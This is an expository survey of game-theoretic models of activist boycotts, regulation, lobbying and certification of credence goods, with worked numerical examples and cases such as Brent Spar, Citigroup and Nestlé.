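Each side's rate depends on the other's, because a firm holds out longer if it expects the activist to quit soon, and an activist quits sooner if it expects a long fight. The table shows the solution to the two equations for d = 0.1, c = 1, b = 2, l = 1 and L<sub>A</sub> = 1.

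| Firm's average staying power | Rate at which the firm gives in | Rate at which the activist quits | Average length | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 1.4 years | 94% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 2.9 years | 61% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.2 years | 11% |

The chance of success is φ/(φ + ρ). Making the firm four times as tough cuts the rate at which it gives in by a factor of almost 14, because the activist also becomes more inclined to give up. Boycotts last longest when the opponents are well matched. A short boycott may mean that the firm was soft or that the activist saw no hope of winning.

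### What changed between the drafts

In a 2015 draft, Egorov and Harstad assumed that the costs of a boycott stay constant and that both sides know them. They studied a mixed-strategy equilibrium, so each side had to quit at a rate that left the other indifferent between quitting and continuing.

If the activist values success twice as much, it is willing to continue with half the chance of winning. The firm therefore gives in at half the rate, and the boycott becomes less likely to succeed. By the same logic, a boycott is more likely to succeed if self-regulation is expensive for the firm. The draft attributes the first result to the activist's inability to commit to a longer boycott from the start.

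Rising costs and private information remove the oddity and seem to make the effect of determination much more realistic. Each side now has a definite moment at which it prefers to quit, and the outcome looks random only because nobody else knows that moment. Doubling b to 4 against the toughest firm in the table makes the activist more patient, so the firm gives in sooner and the chance of success rises from 11 to 32 percent.

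### Before the boycott

The firm can also self-regulate before a boycott starts. In the first row of the table, self-regulating costs it 10 in today's money, but a boycott would cost it only about 9.1 on average because the activist might quit. The firm therefore has no reason to self-regulate early unless the launch of a boycott does immediate damage.

Suppose launching the boycott immediately costs the firm 5, because customers hear about the dispute, and costs the activist 1 to organise. The activist would expect to gain about 11.7 from launching, but would gain 20 without any effort if the firm changed first. The circular reasoning from the retailer example applies here too.

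In equilibrium, the activist launches a boycott at a rate of about 0.25 a year and the firm self-regulates at a rate of about 0.14. A boycott breaks out 63 percent of the time, and the firm self-regulates first in the other 37 percent. If the launch cost the firm 10 instead, a smaller risk of a boycott would be enough to make it consider self-regulating, and boycotts would break out only 44 percent of the time. Egorov and Harstad use this effect to explain why companies with famous brands often change their practices before anyone boycotts them.

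The activist does not boycott the toughest firm in the table. It would probably lose and then bear the cost of giving up, so starting a boycott would leave it about 7.5 worse off even before the cost of organising. The firm knows this, so it never changes. A boycott of the middle firm is barely worthwhile, so an activist with these payoffs should start a boycott only if its chance of winning is at least about 60 percent.

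Actual boycotts seem to do worse. Monroe Friedman counted 90 boycotts in the United States between 1970 and 1980 and judged only about a quarter of them at least partly successful. Such counts leave out firms that gave in early, but that omission doesn't explain why activists start so many boycotts they lose. The activists may be too optimistic, or they may gain from the boycott itself. Egorov and Harstad allow for the second possibility by letting the cost of launching be negative, since a boycott can bring publicity and new members. In the equilibrium they emphasise in the 2015 draft, an activist facing a firm without a regulator starts a boycott only for such gains. This fits Fioretti and colleagues' finding that newer organisations time their campaigns for press coverage.

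### A firm and a regulator

In the version of the model without an activist, a regulator wants the firm to change and values the change at s a year. Imposing it by law costs the regulator q a year in monitoring and the firm an extra k a year in paperwork and clumsy rules, so both would prefer self-regulation to a law.

If the firm had no way to change credibly on its own, the regulator would act immediately. But if it can self-regulate, the regulator has a reason to wait and save the cost of monitoring, which gives the firm a reason to wait too. Once again, the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies:

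- rate of self-regulation = d(s − q)/q
- rate of public regulation = dc/k

Suppose s is 1, q is 0.2 and k is 0.5, with the firm's other costs as before. By waiting a year, the regulator gives up a return of about 0.8 for the chance of saving 2 in monitoring costs, so it is indifferent between acting and waiting if the firm self-regulates at a rate of 0.4 per year. The firm saves 1 by waiting a year but risks an extra cost of 5, so it is indifferent if the regulator acts at a rate of 0.2 per year. On average, 1.7 years pass before either acts, and the regulator acts first one time in three.

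If monitoring becomes more expensive and q rises to 0.5, the regulator is willing to wait even when the firm is less likely to concede. The firm takes advantage of this and self-regulates at a rate of only 0.1. The average delay doubles to 3.3 years, and the regulator has to act in two out of three cases. A dispute is therefore more likely to end in a law when the law costs more to administer, although higher costs might be expected to discourage the regulator from acting.

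Self-regulation costs less than a law, but the regulator gains nothing from it on average because the loss from delay cancels the saving. With q at 0.2, the regulator's expected payoff is 8 whether or not the firm can self-regulate. The option to self-regulate lowers the firm's expected cost from 15 to 10. The activist, who cannot act, expects to gain about 17.1, compared with 20 from an immediate law.

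### All three together

This version of the game adds a possible boycott. The calculations follow the 2015 draft, which treats boycott costs as known and constant. As before, a boycott costs the firm 5 and costs the activist 1 to launch. Continuing it costs the activist 0.2 a year.

The threat of a boycott now adds to the threat of regulation in pushing the firm to self-regulate. Without the activist, the regulator had to act at a rate of 0.2 to make the firm willing to do so. In this example, a law and the launch of a boycott each cost the firm an extra 5, so each boycott the firm expects replaces one intervention by the regulator. In the equilibrium that Egorov and Harstad emphasise, the activist launches boycotts at a rate of about 0.18, and the regulator's rate before a boycott falls to about 0.02. The firm still self-regulates at a rate of 0.4, because that rate depends only on the regulator's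 payoffs.

The activist's threat therefore slows regulation, lowering the combined rate of public regulation and self-regulation before a boycott from 0.6 to 0.42. Once a boycott starts, the regulator's rate rises to 0.27, which is why the activist boycotts. After subtracting the launch cost, the activist expects a payoff of about 16.1, which is 1 less than when it could not boycott.

Crowding out also works in the other direction, since in equilibrium the activist quits sooner when there is a regulator. The firm may still face a law after the activist quits, whereas without a regulator it could carry on as before. It therefore gains less from the activist quitting, and will hold out only if the activist is more likely to quit.

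Adding a regulator also reverses who gains from private politics. The table shows the firm's total cost and the activist's total gain in today's money. The figures without a regulator come from the version of the model with rising costs.

| | Cost to the firm | Gain to the activist |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator, and the firm cannot self-regulate | 0 | 0 |
| No regulator, and the firm can self-regulate | 10 | 11.7 |
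| Regulator, and the firm cannot self-regulate | 15 | 20 |
| Regulator, and the firm can self-regulate | 10 | 16.1 to 17.1 |

Without a regulator, a firm's ability to change its own practices exposes it to pressure, which helps the activist and hurts the firm. With a regulator, a firm that couldn't change on its own would face a law immediately. Being able to change therefore helps the firm avoid the law's extra cost, but hurts the activist by delaying the change.

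The activist can get the higher figure in the last row by never boycotting. This is also an equilibrium with these numbers, because the regulator goes back to a rate of 0.2 and the activist has no reason to spend anything on a boycott. If launching a boycott cost the activist more than about 1.1, staying out would be its best choice even if the regulator never acted before a boycott. An activist can therefore gain from a higher launch cost.

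These results depend heavily on the regulator's exact timing. The regulator in the draft does not care whether a boycott is under way and is indifferent between acting and waiting. It acts more often during a boycott only because the activist would otherwise give up, whereas an official who worries about press coverage would have a motive of their own. Egorov and Harstad note that if the regulator disliked boycotts, the firm would self-regulate faster during one, so the draft's prediction that a boycott leaves the firm's rate of self-regulation unchanged is fragile.

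The activist in this model can influence the regulator only by boycotting the firm. *Informing Markets vs. Regulators* (Egorov and Harstad, 2019), a later work in progress, lets activists investigate a product and choose whether to take their findings to officials or to buyers. This seems a more natural way for an activist to speed up a law.

### Brent Spar, Citigroup and Nestlé

Greenpeace activists occupied the Brent Spar, an oil storage tank that Shell planned to sink. Shell used water cannons against others who tried to land, and the confrontation attracted wide television coverage. Sales at Shell's German stations fell by as much as 40 percent. On June 20, 1995, Shell called its position "untenable" and said the tank had gained a symbolic importance out of all proportion to its effect on the environment.

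Egorov and Harstad (2018), in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive*, say that governments fully supported Shell's original plan and that Greenpeace could succeed only by turning to consumers. This makes Brent Spar look like the game without a regulator, played against a firm that could not hold out for long. But Shell also complained in its statement that many politicians and ministers were openly hostile and that several had called for boycotts, so by the time it gave in, it had reason to worry about governments as well as consumers.

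Citigroup held out much longer. Students cut up their Citibank cards at Columbia University, and protesters picketed the homes of senior executives. According to Egorov and Harstad, RAN was almost ready to give up when Citigroup's dealings with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, damaged the bank's reputation. They interpret the scandal as giving Citigroup more to gain from repairing its name. In the version with rising costs, we could treat the scandal as reducing Citigroup's staying power, and a fall from 4 to 1 would raise the boycott's chance of success from 11 to 94 percent.

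When a boycott lasts as long as Citigroup's, the firm is probably tough. Boycotts of the softest firm in the table last more than four years about one time in 20, compared with one time in six for the toughest. An activist whose boycott has already lasted four years should therefore expect to lose unless something changes.

The on-and-off boycotts of Nestlé ended in public regulation instead, as in India. Egorov and Harstad report that the company occasionally made minor concessions and later went back on them. The outcome fits the model's prediction that boycotts can lead to laws when a regulator is present, but the broken concessions do not fit its assumption that self-regulation is permanent. If a firm can undo its concessions, the activist gains less from them and has more reason to want a law. The basic model also allows only one boycott, but Egorov and Harstad find that their results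 hold when the activist can run several.

Sometimes the regulator moves first. In 2010 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to ban free toys with meals that failed its nutritional standards, and then overrode the mayor's veto. McDonald's got around the ban by charging 10 cents for the toy. Egorov and Harstad use the case to show that public action can make a campaign unnecessary. But the case also weakens their assumption that the activist benefits equally from a law and from self-regulation, because a company that changes voluntarily is less likely to look for a loophole.

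### The United States and Europe

Egorov and Harstad suggest that competition helps determine whether activists or governments settle a dispute. In a competitive industry, close substitutes make a boycott easy to join, and the target has thin profit margins and may not win its customers back. In the model, this means the activist can hold out longer than it otherwise could and the firm cannot hold out as long, so the firm gives in quickly or changes its practices before a boycott starts. In a concentrated industry, a boycott is hard for the activist to sustain and easy for the firm to endure, so the issue is more likely to reach the regulator.

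Egorov and Harstad apply their model to the difference between the United States, which has more activism and self-regulation, and Europe, where public regulation is more common. American firms often compete in a large domestic market, while differences in law, language and taste still divide the European market. Airlines are an exception, since four carriers dominate the American market and Europe has many low-cost competitors. Egorov and Harstad point out that Americans seldom boycott airlines, even after a passenger was dragged off a United flight in 2017.

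This comparison illustrates the theory but does not test it. The two continents differ in their courts, political parties and trust in government, any of which might explain why Europeans rely more on public regulation. The individual cases are also ambiguous. The boycott of Shell was most effective in Germany, and Nestlé, Egorov and Harstad's example of a dominant company, sells many products that shoppers can easily replace. A test would compare similar disputes in industries whose competitiveness had changed for an unrelated reason, and would count the firms that changed their behavior without a boycott.

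In the game between a firm and a regulator, lower administrative costs make public regulation less likely, because firms hurry to change before the regulator acts. So we also can't explain Europe's laws simply by assuming that its regulators are more efficient.

### When public opinion shifts

In both versions of the model, boycott costs may rise steadily or stay constant, but an event like Citigroup's Enron troubles cannot change them unexpectedly once the boycott is under way. Gieczewski's *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (2023), published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2025, lets the costs of fighting change at random as events favor one side or the other. Both sides can see these changes but cannot predict them.

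In a boycott, the changing condition could be public opinion. Each side quits when opinion has moved far enough against it, and between these two points both continue, hoping opinion will move their way. The model has essentially one equilibrium, in which neither side randomizes. A side that values winning more, or loses less by fighting, is more likely to win. This result agrees with Egorov and Harstad's published model and contradicts their 2015 draft. The mixed equilibrium of a standard war of attrition favors the weaker side, which Gieczewski calls implausible.

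Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, raise a related objection. They find that mixed equilibria disappear if conditions vary at random and the two sides get different payoffs from quitting, however small the randomness and the difference. This counts against the boycott stage of the 2015 draft. The published version avoids the problem in that stage by replacing randomizing with hidden staying power. The objection applies less directly to the firm's game with the regulator, which is not a war of attrition.

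Gieczewski also allows partial concessions, which Egorov and Harstad's firm cannot make. A partial concession helps only if it reduces the opponent's stake by a larger proportion than one's own. Suppose a complete switch to better wood would cost the furniture retailer $50 million and is worth $10 million to the activist, but one famous forest accounts for $10 million of the cost and $7 million of the benefit. If the retailer gives up wood from that forest, the activist has only $3 million left to fight for, while the retailer still has $40 million to protect. If each forest made up the same share of the retailer's cost as of the activist's benefit, the concession would achieve nothing. Private information would complicate this, because the activist might take a partial concession as a sign that the retailer was weakening.

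The model has a single equilibrium partly because a side might come to enjoy the fight. Gieczewski's example is a boycott that becomes free publicity for the firm when the public turns against the activists, much as the calls to boycott Goya did. The model also assumes that opinion doesn't tend to drift back towards the middle. This is harder to accept for boycotts because public anger often fades, as the short-lived effects of the Goya and cottage cheese campaigns suggest. A firm that expects anger to fade has good reason to wait, even when opinion is strongly against it.

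## Activists facing a regulator captured by industry: Daubanes and Rochet's model

In 2015 Dunkin' Donuts stopped using potentially toxic nanoparticles that the US Food and Drug Administration allowed, after the activist non-governmental organisation (NGO) As You Sow organised a hostile shareholder resolution against the company. *The Rise of NGO Activism* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2016) models a regulator that has already approved a practice that activists oppose, perhaps because industry influenced it. A regulator whose decisions favour the industry it oversees is called captured. In Egorov and Harstad's model, by contrast, the regulator may wait before acting, but it is honest and wants the same change as the activist.

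### Who knows what

A company needs approval for a project that would earn it a profit but harm other people. The project is good for society if the profit exceeds the harm. Only the regulator learns how large the harm will be. The activist has no legal right to inspect anything, so it has to estimate the harm and can be badly wrong. During the dispute over the Brent Spar oil storage tank, Greenpeace thought the tank held 5,000 tons of oil when it held about 50.

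The company first decides whether to lobby. The regulator then learns how harmful the project would be and approves or rejects it. If the regulator approves it, the activist estimates the harm and decides whether to mobilise by committing staff and money and publicising the issue. If the activist mobilises, the company can abandon the project or face a campaign.

Lobbying makes the regulator count each dollar of profit as worth 1 + α dollars, so it approves a project if

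(1 + α) × profit ≥ harm.

Suppose a timber company wants a permit to log a forest and would earn $100 million from it. The logging has a 75% chance of doing $20 million of harm and a 25% chance of doing $180 million. An honest regulator would approve only the less harmful project, and society would gain $60 million on average.

### Solving the model backwards

If the company defies the activist, the campaign does damage that is equally likely to be any amount from zero to some maximum. The more the activist mobilises, the higher the maximum. Daubanes and Rochet assume that at least half the damage would remain even if the company conceded later, so a late concession is not worthwhile. The company therefore concedes as soon as the activist mobilises if the average damage would at least equal its profit. Here the activist must mobilise enough to raise the maximum to $200 million. Suppose mobilising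 on that scale costs the activist $30 million.

No campaign ever takes place in this equilibrium. Daubanes and Rochet (2016) show in *A Theory of NGO Activism* that this holds as long as at least one seventeenth of the damage would persist. They defend the result with Baron's point that most firms change before any campaign starts, but two of their own examples, Dunkin' Donuts and Citigroup, conceded only after campaigns.

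The activist opposes an approved project if

expected harm ≥ (1 + 2γ − β) × profit,

where γ is the cost of mobilising per dollar of threatened damage and β is the activist's bias against profit. With γ at 0.15 and β at 0.3, the activist counts a dollar of profit as worth 70 cents, and it opposes projects that it expects to do at least $100 million of harm.

The activist's expectations depend on the regulator. If the regulator approves only good projects, the activist infers that an approved project is good and leaves it alone. If the regulator approves everything, the activist learns nothing from an approval. The average project does $60 million of harm, so the activist acts only if it gets an alarming estimate.

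The regulator approves the harmful project only if it values a dollar of profit at $1.80 or more. Lobbying affects the decision only if it raises the regulator's valuation to this threshold, and further lobbying adds nothing. The activist doesn't change the threshold, because an abandoned project brings neither profit nor harm. It would take more lobbying to persuade a regulator that also dislikes protests.

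Suppose the company would need to spend $2 million on lobbying. Without an activist, lobbying wins the company an extra $100 million one time in four, or $25 million on average, so the company lobbies. With an activist, the company may have to abandon the harmful project even if it lobbies. It may also lose a good project, because the activist no longer trusts the regulator's approval.

The table shows how the outcome depends on the typical error in the activist's estimate (the standard deviation of a normally distributed error). The two middle columns show how often the activist would oppose each kind of project if the company lobbied.

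| Typical error | Harmful projects opposed | Good projects opposed | Does the company lobby? | Average gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No activist | – | – | Yes | $38 million |
| $40 million | 96% | 1% | No | $60 million |
| $80 million | 67% | 6% | Yes | $41.4 million |
| $160 million | 27% | 5% | Yes | $36.9 million |

With an error of $40 million, lobbying would gain the company an average of $1.1 million from harmful projects and lose it $0.9 million from good ones. That isn't worth the $2 million cost of lobbying, so the company doesn't lobby, the regulator decides honestly and the activist never has to mobilise.

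Daubanes and Rochet's condition for lobbying leaves out the good projects the company would lose. Including these projects doesn't change who lobbies in this example, but it generally makes lobbying less attractive, so their model probably understates how much activists deter lobbying.

Deterrence also requires the activist to know about the lobbying. If the activist trusted every approval, the company could spend $2 million on secret lobbying and gain $25 million. American companies must disclose their spending on federal lobbying, but subtler influence, such as the prospect of an industry job for a helpful official, would be harder to detect.

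### When activism helps and when it blocks good projects

Activism always raises total welfare when it stops the lobbying. If the company lobbies anyway, activism can raise welfare only if mobilising costs less than the net harm it prevents and the activist is well enough informed. In the example, mobilising costs $30 million and the harmful project does $80 million more harm than it earns in profit, so the first condition is met and the result depends on how well informed the activist is.

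Stopping a project costs society the $100 million profit plus the $30 million spent on mobilising, so it is worthwhile only if the expected harm exceeds $130 million. The activist gives less weight to the company's profit, so it acts once the expected harm reaches $100 million. With an error of $80 million, the projects it opposes would do $146 million of harm on average, and society gains. With an error of $160 million, the average is only $120 million, so the activist still takes part but society would be better off without it.

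A better-informed activist can oppose more good projects. The activist opposes 6 percent of them when its estimate has an error of $80 million, but only 5 percent when the error is $160 million, because it seldom trusts such a poor estimate enough to act.

Making lobbying more expensive can also leave society worse off. With an error of $80 million, the company would still lobby if the cost rose from $2 million to $3 million, and society would lose the extra million. At $4 million, the company would stop. Daubanes and Rochet apply this reasoning to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened US financial regulation and led banks to lobby more. They suggest that the reform made influence more expensive, but not enough to stop banks from lobbying.

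Daubanes and Rochet call activism a complement to public regulation and "not a substitute". In the best case in the table, the regulator makes every decision, and the activist only keeps the regulator honest. When the regulator remains captured, the activist has to act as a substitute and is much less effective. Even with an error of $80 million, the activist lets a third of the harmful projects through.

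### Why activism has grown

Daubanes and Rochet attribute the growth of activism partly to larger projects. In their model, influencing the regulator costs the same whatever the project's size, so doubling the logging project would double the profit from lobbying. Like Baron and Diermeier, they also credit the internet, and add that it gives activists better information about projects.

Daubanes and Rochet cite a database in which 831 organisations made more than 18,000 criticisms of companies worldwide between 2002 and 2014. Over the same years, American activist groups spent $2.3 billion on lobbying, while American companies spent more than $36 billion. This gap makes it plausible that activists prefer confronting a company to competing with it for a regulator's attention. They also point to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, which revealed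 industry influence over the responsible regulators. These cases show that regulatory capture happens, but they do not establish that it causes activism.

Daubanes and Rochet compared lobbying with critical reports by activist groups in nine sectors of the American economy. When a sector's lobbying rose by $100 million, activists published about 15 more critical reports on it that year. Fifty critical reports were associated with $65 million less lobbying the following year. For the published version, Daubanes and Rochet (2019) re-estimated both relationships, allowing for changes that affected all sectors in the same year. The estimates fell to 13 reports and $32 million. They call the results suggestive and do not claim to show cause and effect.

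Critical reports fell from 698 in 2003 to 218 in 2012, while lobbying roughly doubled between 2002 and 2010, a pattern that is awkward for the theory. The theory is also hard to test, because few reports could mean either that activists are absent or that they deter lobbying so effectively that they have nothing to oppose. The lobbying figures also include efforts to influence Congress, whereas the model is about regulators.

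*Watchdogs of the invisible hand*, an article in the *Journal of Development Economics*, instead links the growth of activism to globalization, using a model of how pressure on multinational firms affects competition and entry in an industry. Both explanations could be right.

### Biased activists and their donors

Activists may be no more trustworthy than the regulator. The model allows for this by including an activist biased against profit, and strong bias can be useful. Suppose the activist gives no weight to profit, so that it opposes any project expected to do at least $30 million of harm. With an error of $160 million, it would oppose 98 percent of the harmful projects that a captured regulator approved, but also 87 percent of the good ones, so lobbying would be disastrous for the company. If the company doesn't lobby, the activist knows that an approved project does only $20 million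 of harm and doesn't oppose it.

Strong bias helps only while the activist is willing to leave a good project unopposed. If mobilising cost just $10 million, the same activist would oppose every project, including those it knew to be good. Daubanes and Rochet exclude this case by assuming that an activist with no information would not oppose the project.

The model is less useful for studying donors, because Daubanes and Rochet define activists as independent of special interests. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a donor with ties to the timber company will keep the activist quiet. Even with an error of only $40 million, lobbying would then bring the company about $2.7 million on average and cost $2 million, so the company would lobby again. Society's average gain would fall from $60 million to about $48 million. A donor could also be a competitor who wants to block a good project,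 which a general bias against profit does not capture.

Daubanes and Rochet expect groups to become less radical as they compete for a wider public. Their example is the Environmental Defense Fund, a large American group that employs economists and has more than a million members. One successful group is weak evidence for a general trend, and groups competing for supporters may also gain more from publicity than from accuracy.

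### Attacks on an activist's credibility

A company can also try to discredit the activist. *Merchants of doubt* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, 2020) models this as a third way of influencing policy, alongside campaign contributions and lobbying with information. As the Erb Institute's *Sowing doubt and undermining science* (2020) explains, policymakers often rely on science-based groups for information, which gives industry a reason to discredit those groups.

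The argument depends on a fixed cost of acting, which makes the policymaker act only when harm is likely enough. Suppose one project in four is harmful and the policymaker will act only if a project is at least 50 percent likely to be harmful. An honest group warns only about harmful projects, while a radical one warns about everything. If the policymaker thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the group is honest, a warning makes harm 62.5 percent likely, which is enough. If the chance that the group is honest falls below two thirds, the policymaker ignores the warning.

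The company could pay for an investigation that clears the group 40 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the policymaker thinking the chance that the group is honest is just under two thirds. The policymaker would then ignore the group's warnings 60 percent of the time, despite knowing who paid for the investigation and interpreting its findings correctly. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, and it works only because the investigation sometimes clears the group.

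Industry can also create an opposing think tank. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon find that the think tank should act as a possible radical rather than a credible moderate, presumably because a credible moderate would have to confirm some of the group's warnings. A think tank can't always create as much doubt as the ideal investigation.

In Daubanes and Rochet's model, the activist needs the public's support rather than a policymaker's, so we can treat an attack on its credibility as making mobilisation more expensive. If the activist's error is $80 million, doubling the cost of mobilisation to $60 million reduces the share of harmful projects it opposes from 67 percent to 52 percent. The activist then no longer benefits society, even though its estimates are as accurate as before.

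## Activists who certify what buyers cannot see: Feddersen and Gilligan's model

An activist's credibility matters most when the public has no other way to learn what a firm does. Someone who eats a can of tuna can't tell whether the fishing boat killed dolphins. Economists call such a product a credence good, because it has a quality that buyers cannot check even after using it.

Slee (2007), in *Happy Shoes II*, shows why a responsible shoemaker struggles to sell its shoes. An ordinary shoemaker charges $100 a pair. A responsible one charges $120 and earns $20 on each pair. A third falsely claims to be just as ethical, charges $115, and earns $25 a pair because it doesn't pay its workers more. Sensible buyers can't tell the last two apart, so they trust neither and buy the $100 shoes.

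Buyers could investigate for themselves, but once one buyer finds out how a shoe is made, the others can use the information for free. Slee (2007), in *Happy Shoes IV*, adds that buyers are hard to organise because they shop alone, want different things and live in different places.

In *Saints and Markets*, Feddersen and Gilligan (2001) add an activist to a market where buyers cannot see how goods are made. Two firms each choose a cheap or a responsible way of producing. The activist checks one of them at random, at no cost, and tells buyers what it found. Buyers then choose which firm to buy from, knowing that the activist has its own aims.

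### When buyers can believe the activist

Suppose the two furniture retailers charge the same fixed price and have half a million customers each. A table earns a profit of $20 if it is made of old-forest wood and $11 if it is made of better wood. Without an activist, each retailer would earn $10 million a year using old-forest wood or $5.5 million using better wood, so neither uses better wood, however much its customers care.

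Now suppose customers expect both retailers to use better wood, and nine in ten would leave a retailer that the activist exposed. A retailer that secretly uses old-forest wood earns $10 million if the activist checks its rival and $1 million if the activist checks its own wood. It averages $5.5 million, no more than it would earn honestly, so both retailers can be responsible in equilibrium. If the two shops were less alike and fewer customers would leave, cheating would earn more than honesty. *Certification Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods* (Sheldon, 2016) explains that the outcome in Feddersen and Gilligan's model also depends on how easily one firm's product replaces the other's. The activist may sustain a market where both firms are responsible or one where only one is.

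All this assumes that customers believe the activist, which can say anything without penalty. Game theorists call such a message *cheap talk*. Customers can still have reason to believe it if, whatever the activist finds, it would rather have them act on the truth than on a lie. This holds for the two retailers. An activist that wants to protect forests gains by sending customers away from a retailer that uses old-forest wood, and would hurt its own cause by sending them away from one that doesn't.

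Even then, the game has another equilibrium in which customers ignore the activist's reports. The activist therefore has no reason to make them accurate, and customers are right to ignore reports that are no better than guesses. An activist with honest intentions can fail because customers don't expect its reports to be informative.

The condition also fails if the activist wants people to buy less of everything. Suppose there is only one retailer, and customers who hear bad news about it buy no table at all. If the activist thinks that even the better wood does some harm, it would condemn the retailer whatever it found, so customers would learn nothing from the condemnation. The activist would have to prove its sincerity some other way, such as by paying for an expensive report, as Van der Made's activist does.

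Prices can cause a similar conflict. If the table made of better wood costs $18 more, a customer who values the difference at $10 should buy the ordinary one. The activist would rather she bought the better one, and so has reason to exaggerate. Feddersen and Gilligan avoid this problem by assuming firms can't set their own prices.

### How a split market can benefit both firms

Once the retailers set their own prices, both may prefer a market with one responsible firm. Suppose their furniture is otherwise identical, a table costs $100 to make, and better wood adds $9 to that cost. One million customers each buy one table a year. The extra amount they would pay for better wood is spread evenly across customers, from nothing to $45.

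If customers can't tell the two kinds of wood apart, both retailers use the cheap kind and undercut each other until the price falls to $100 and neither makes a profit. If customers can rely on one retailer to use better wood, the retailers no longer sell the same thing, and the best prices are as follows.

| | Ordinary retailer | Responsible retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per table | $100 | $109 |
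| Price per table | $118 | $136 |
| Customers | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Annual profit | $7.2 million | $16.2 million |

Customers who would pay at least $18 extra buy from the responsible retailer, and the rest buy from the ordinary one. The ordinary retailer gains without changing anything, because its rival has stopped competing for customers who care only about price. It wouldn't want to switch as well, because the two would then be selling the same table again and price competition would eliminate their profits.

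The responsible retailer still needs a reason not to cheat. If it secretly went back to old-forest wood and kept its price at $136, it would earn $21.6 million. But if the activist exposed the switch before anyone bought, all the customers would go to the cheaper retailer and the cheater would earn nothing. The retailer therefore has no financial reason to cheat as long as the chance of a check is at least one in four. An activist that checks one of the two retailers at random easily meets this condition.

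However, the activist gains nothing directly from exposing this retailer. Both retailers would be selling old-forest wood by then, so moving customers from one to the other would save no trees. The activist needs some other reason to expose it, such as deterring the next retailer or valuing the truth. Because checks and reports are free in the model, even a weak motive of either kind is enough.

*Watching the Watchers* (Mahenc and Volle, 2019) models firms that first decide whether to keep a promise of responsible production and then set prices. Without monitoring, a firm that broke its promise could copy the price of one that kept it, so a high price would not reassure customers and firms would break their promises. An independent auditor makes copying riskier, even if its checks are imperfect. A high price can then be a credible signal, and keeping the promise becomes worthwhile.

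### An activist that does not always tell the truth

Mahenc and Volle interpret Feddersen and Gilligan's activist as a biased certifier that can mislead buyers. Such an activist can still be useful. Customers choosing between two similarly priced shops only need to know which one uses better wood, so the activist can overstate the damage from logging without sending them to the wrong shop.

The activist can even be unfair to some retailers. Suppose half of all retailers use better wood. The activist condemns every offender it checks, but also condemns two in five of the responsible retailers because it dislikes something else about them. Its praise is still completely reliable, since it never praises an offender. Its condemnation is weaker evidence, because two in seven of the retailers it condemns are responsible. Buyers should therefore trust a hostile activist more when it praises a firm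 than when it attacks one.

The bias does weaken the incentive to change. Suppose praise is worth $10 million more to a retailer than condemnation, and the retailer has an even chance of being checked. With an honest activist, switching to better wood would raise its expected profit by $5 million before the cost of the wood. With the biased one, the gain is $3 million, because only three in five of the responsible retailers it checks receive praise. A retailer that could switch for $2 million would do so in either case, but one that needed $4 million would switch only if the activist were honest.

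Real activists also choose which findings to publish. Greenpeace mostly exposes bad firms, while the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, picks out good ones. In Glachant and Moineville's (2012) model, activists specialise in the same way, and the size of an activist's budget determines whether it exposes bad firms or picks out good ones.

### Why buyers may be worse off

In the split market, customers of the ordinary retailer pay $118 for a table that used to cost them $100. Customers of the responsible retailer pay $36 more than before, which is more than the better wood is worth to many of them. Only the 200,000 who would pay more than $36 extra for it are better off, so most customers would have preferred to remain ignorant, unless they also benefit from the forests. Together, customers lose $9.9 million a year, and the retailers gain $23.4 million.

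This depends on the shops having competed fiercely before the activist's reports. Suppose instead that keeping a shop open costs $5 million a year and that customers would pay up to $140 for an ordinary table. Two identical shops would both lose money, so only one would open, and it would charge $140. An activist's reports would allow a second shop to open, and every customer would pay less. Sheldon describes the same reversal in models of food labels, where a label can let either a new competitor enter or two existing firms compete less fiercely.

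Activists may also displace better alternatives. *Globalization, Credence Goods and International Civil Society* models firms that move production to low-cost countries, which prompts activists to start monitoring them. For some levels of trade costs, consumers would be better off without activists. Poorer countries may also invest less in their own regulators, because buyers in rich countries are willing to pay activists to monitor firms instead.

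### An industry standard under pressure

An activist can also press firms to certify themselves. In Baron (2011), *Credence attributes, voluntary organizations, and social pressure*, firms join an organisation that sets a common standard. A third party verifies that members meet the standard, so buyers have no reason to doubt them. Members sell to people who will pay for the standard, and other firms sell the ordinary product.

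An activist demands a higher standard than the organisation would choose on its own. The organisation sets its standard, and the activist then campaigns to raise it. Setting a higher standard at the start makes the campaign less likely to succeed, but it costs the members money if the campaign would have failed anyway.

Suppose the furniture retailers' association prefers a standard of 20 percent better wood, and the activist demands 60 percent. Moving 10 points above its preferred standard costs the association $1 million, and the cost grows with the square of the distance, so accepting the demand would cost $16 million. If the association stays at 20 percent, the activist's campaign has an even chance of forcing it to 60. That chance falls steadily as the standard rises, reaching zero at 60.

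The association does best with a standard of about 33 percent. This reduces the campaign's chance of success to one in three and the association's expected cost from $8 million to about $6.5 million. Baron similarly finds that the organisation compromises between its own preference and the activist's demand. Public sympathy for the campaign and stronger demand from buyers raise the standard, while higher costs lower it.

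Baron also finds that a larger organisation sets a lower standard. Recruiting more firms to a scheme is therefore not necessarily progress for an activist, because the standard may fall as the scheme grows. Activists can also create their own labels to compete with the industry's, which raises the separate question of how the two standards affect each other.

### Monitoring an industry with many firms

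The activist in Feddersen and Gilligan's model watches only two firms. *Watchdogs of the invisible hand* instead models an industry that firms can enter or leave, and finds that the same industry may settle into a state with few firms, most of them responsible, or one with many firms, most of them not responsible.

For example, suppose furniture retailers share $120 million a year in profit before two costs. Each pays $6 million to keep a shop open, and those that use better wood pay another $4 million. An activist has the staff to check ten retailers a year. A retailer that is exposed loses $6 million in business to its rivals.

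With 12 retailers, each has a five in six chance of being checked. Using old-forest wood would cost a retailer $5 million on average, more than the $4 million it would save, so all 12 use better wood. Each takes in $10 million and spends $10 million, so the market can't support a thirteenth. With 20 retailers, the chance of a check falls to one in two and the average loss to $3 million, so they all use old-forest wood. Each takes in $6 million, which just covers its costs. On average, a retailer gains as much when its rivals are exposed as it loses when it is exposed itself.

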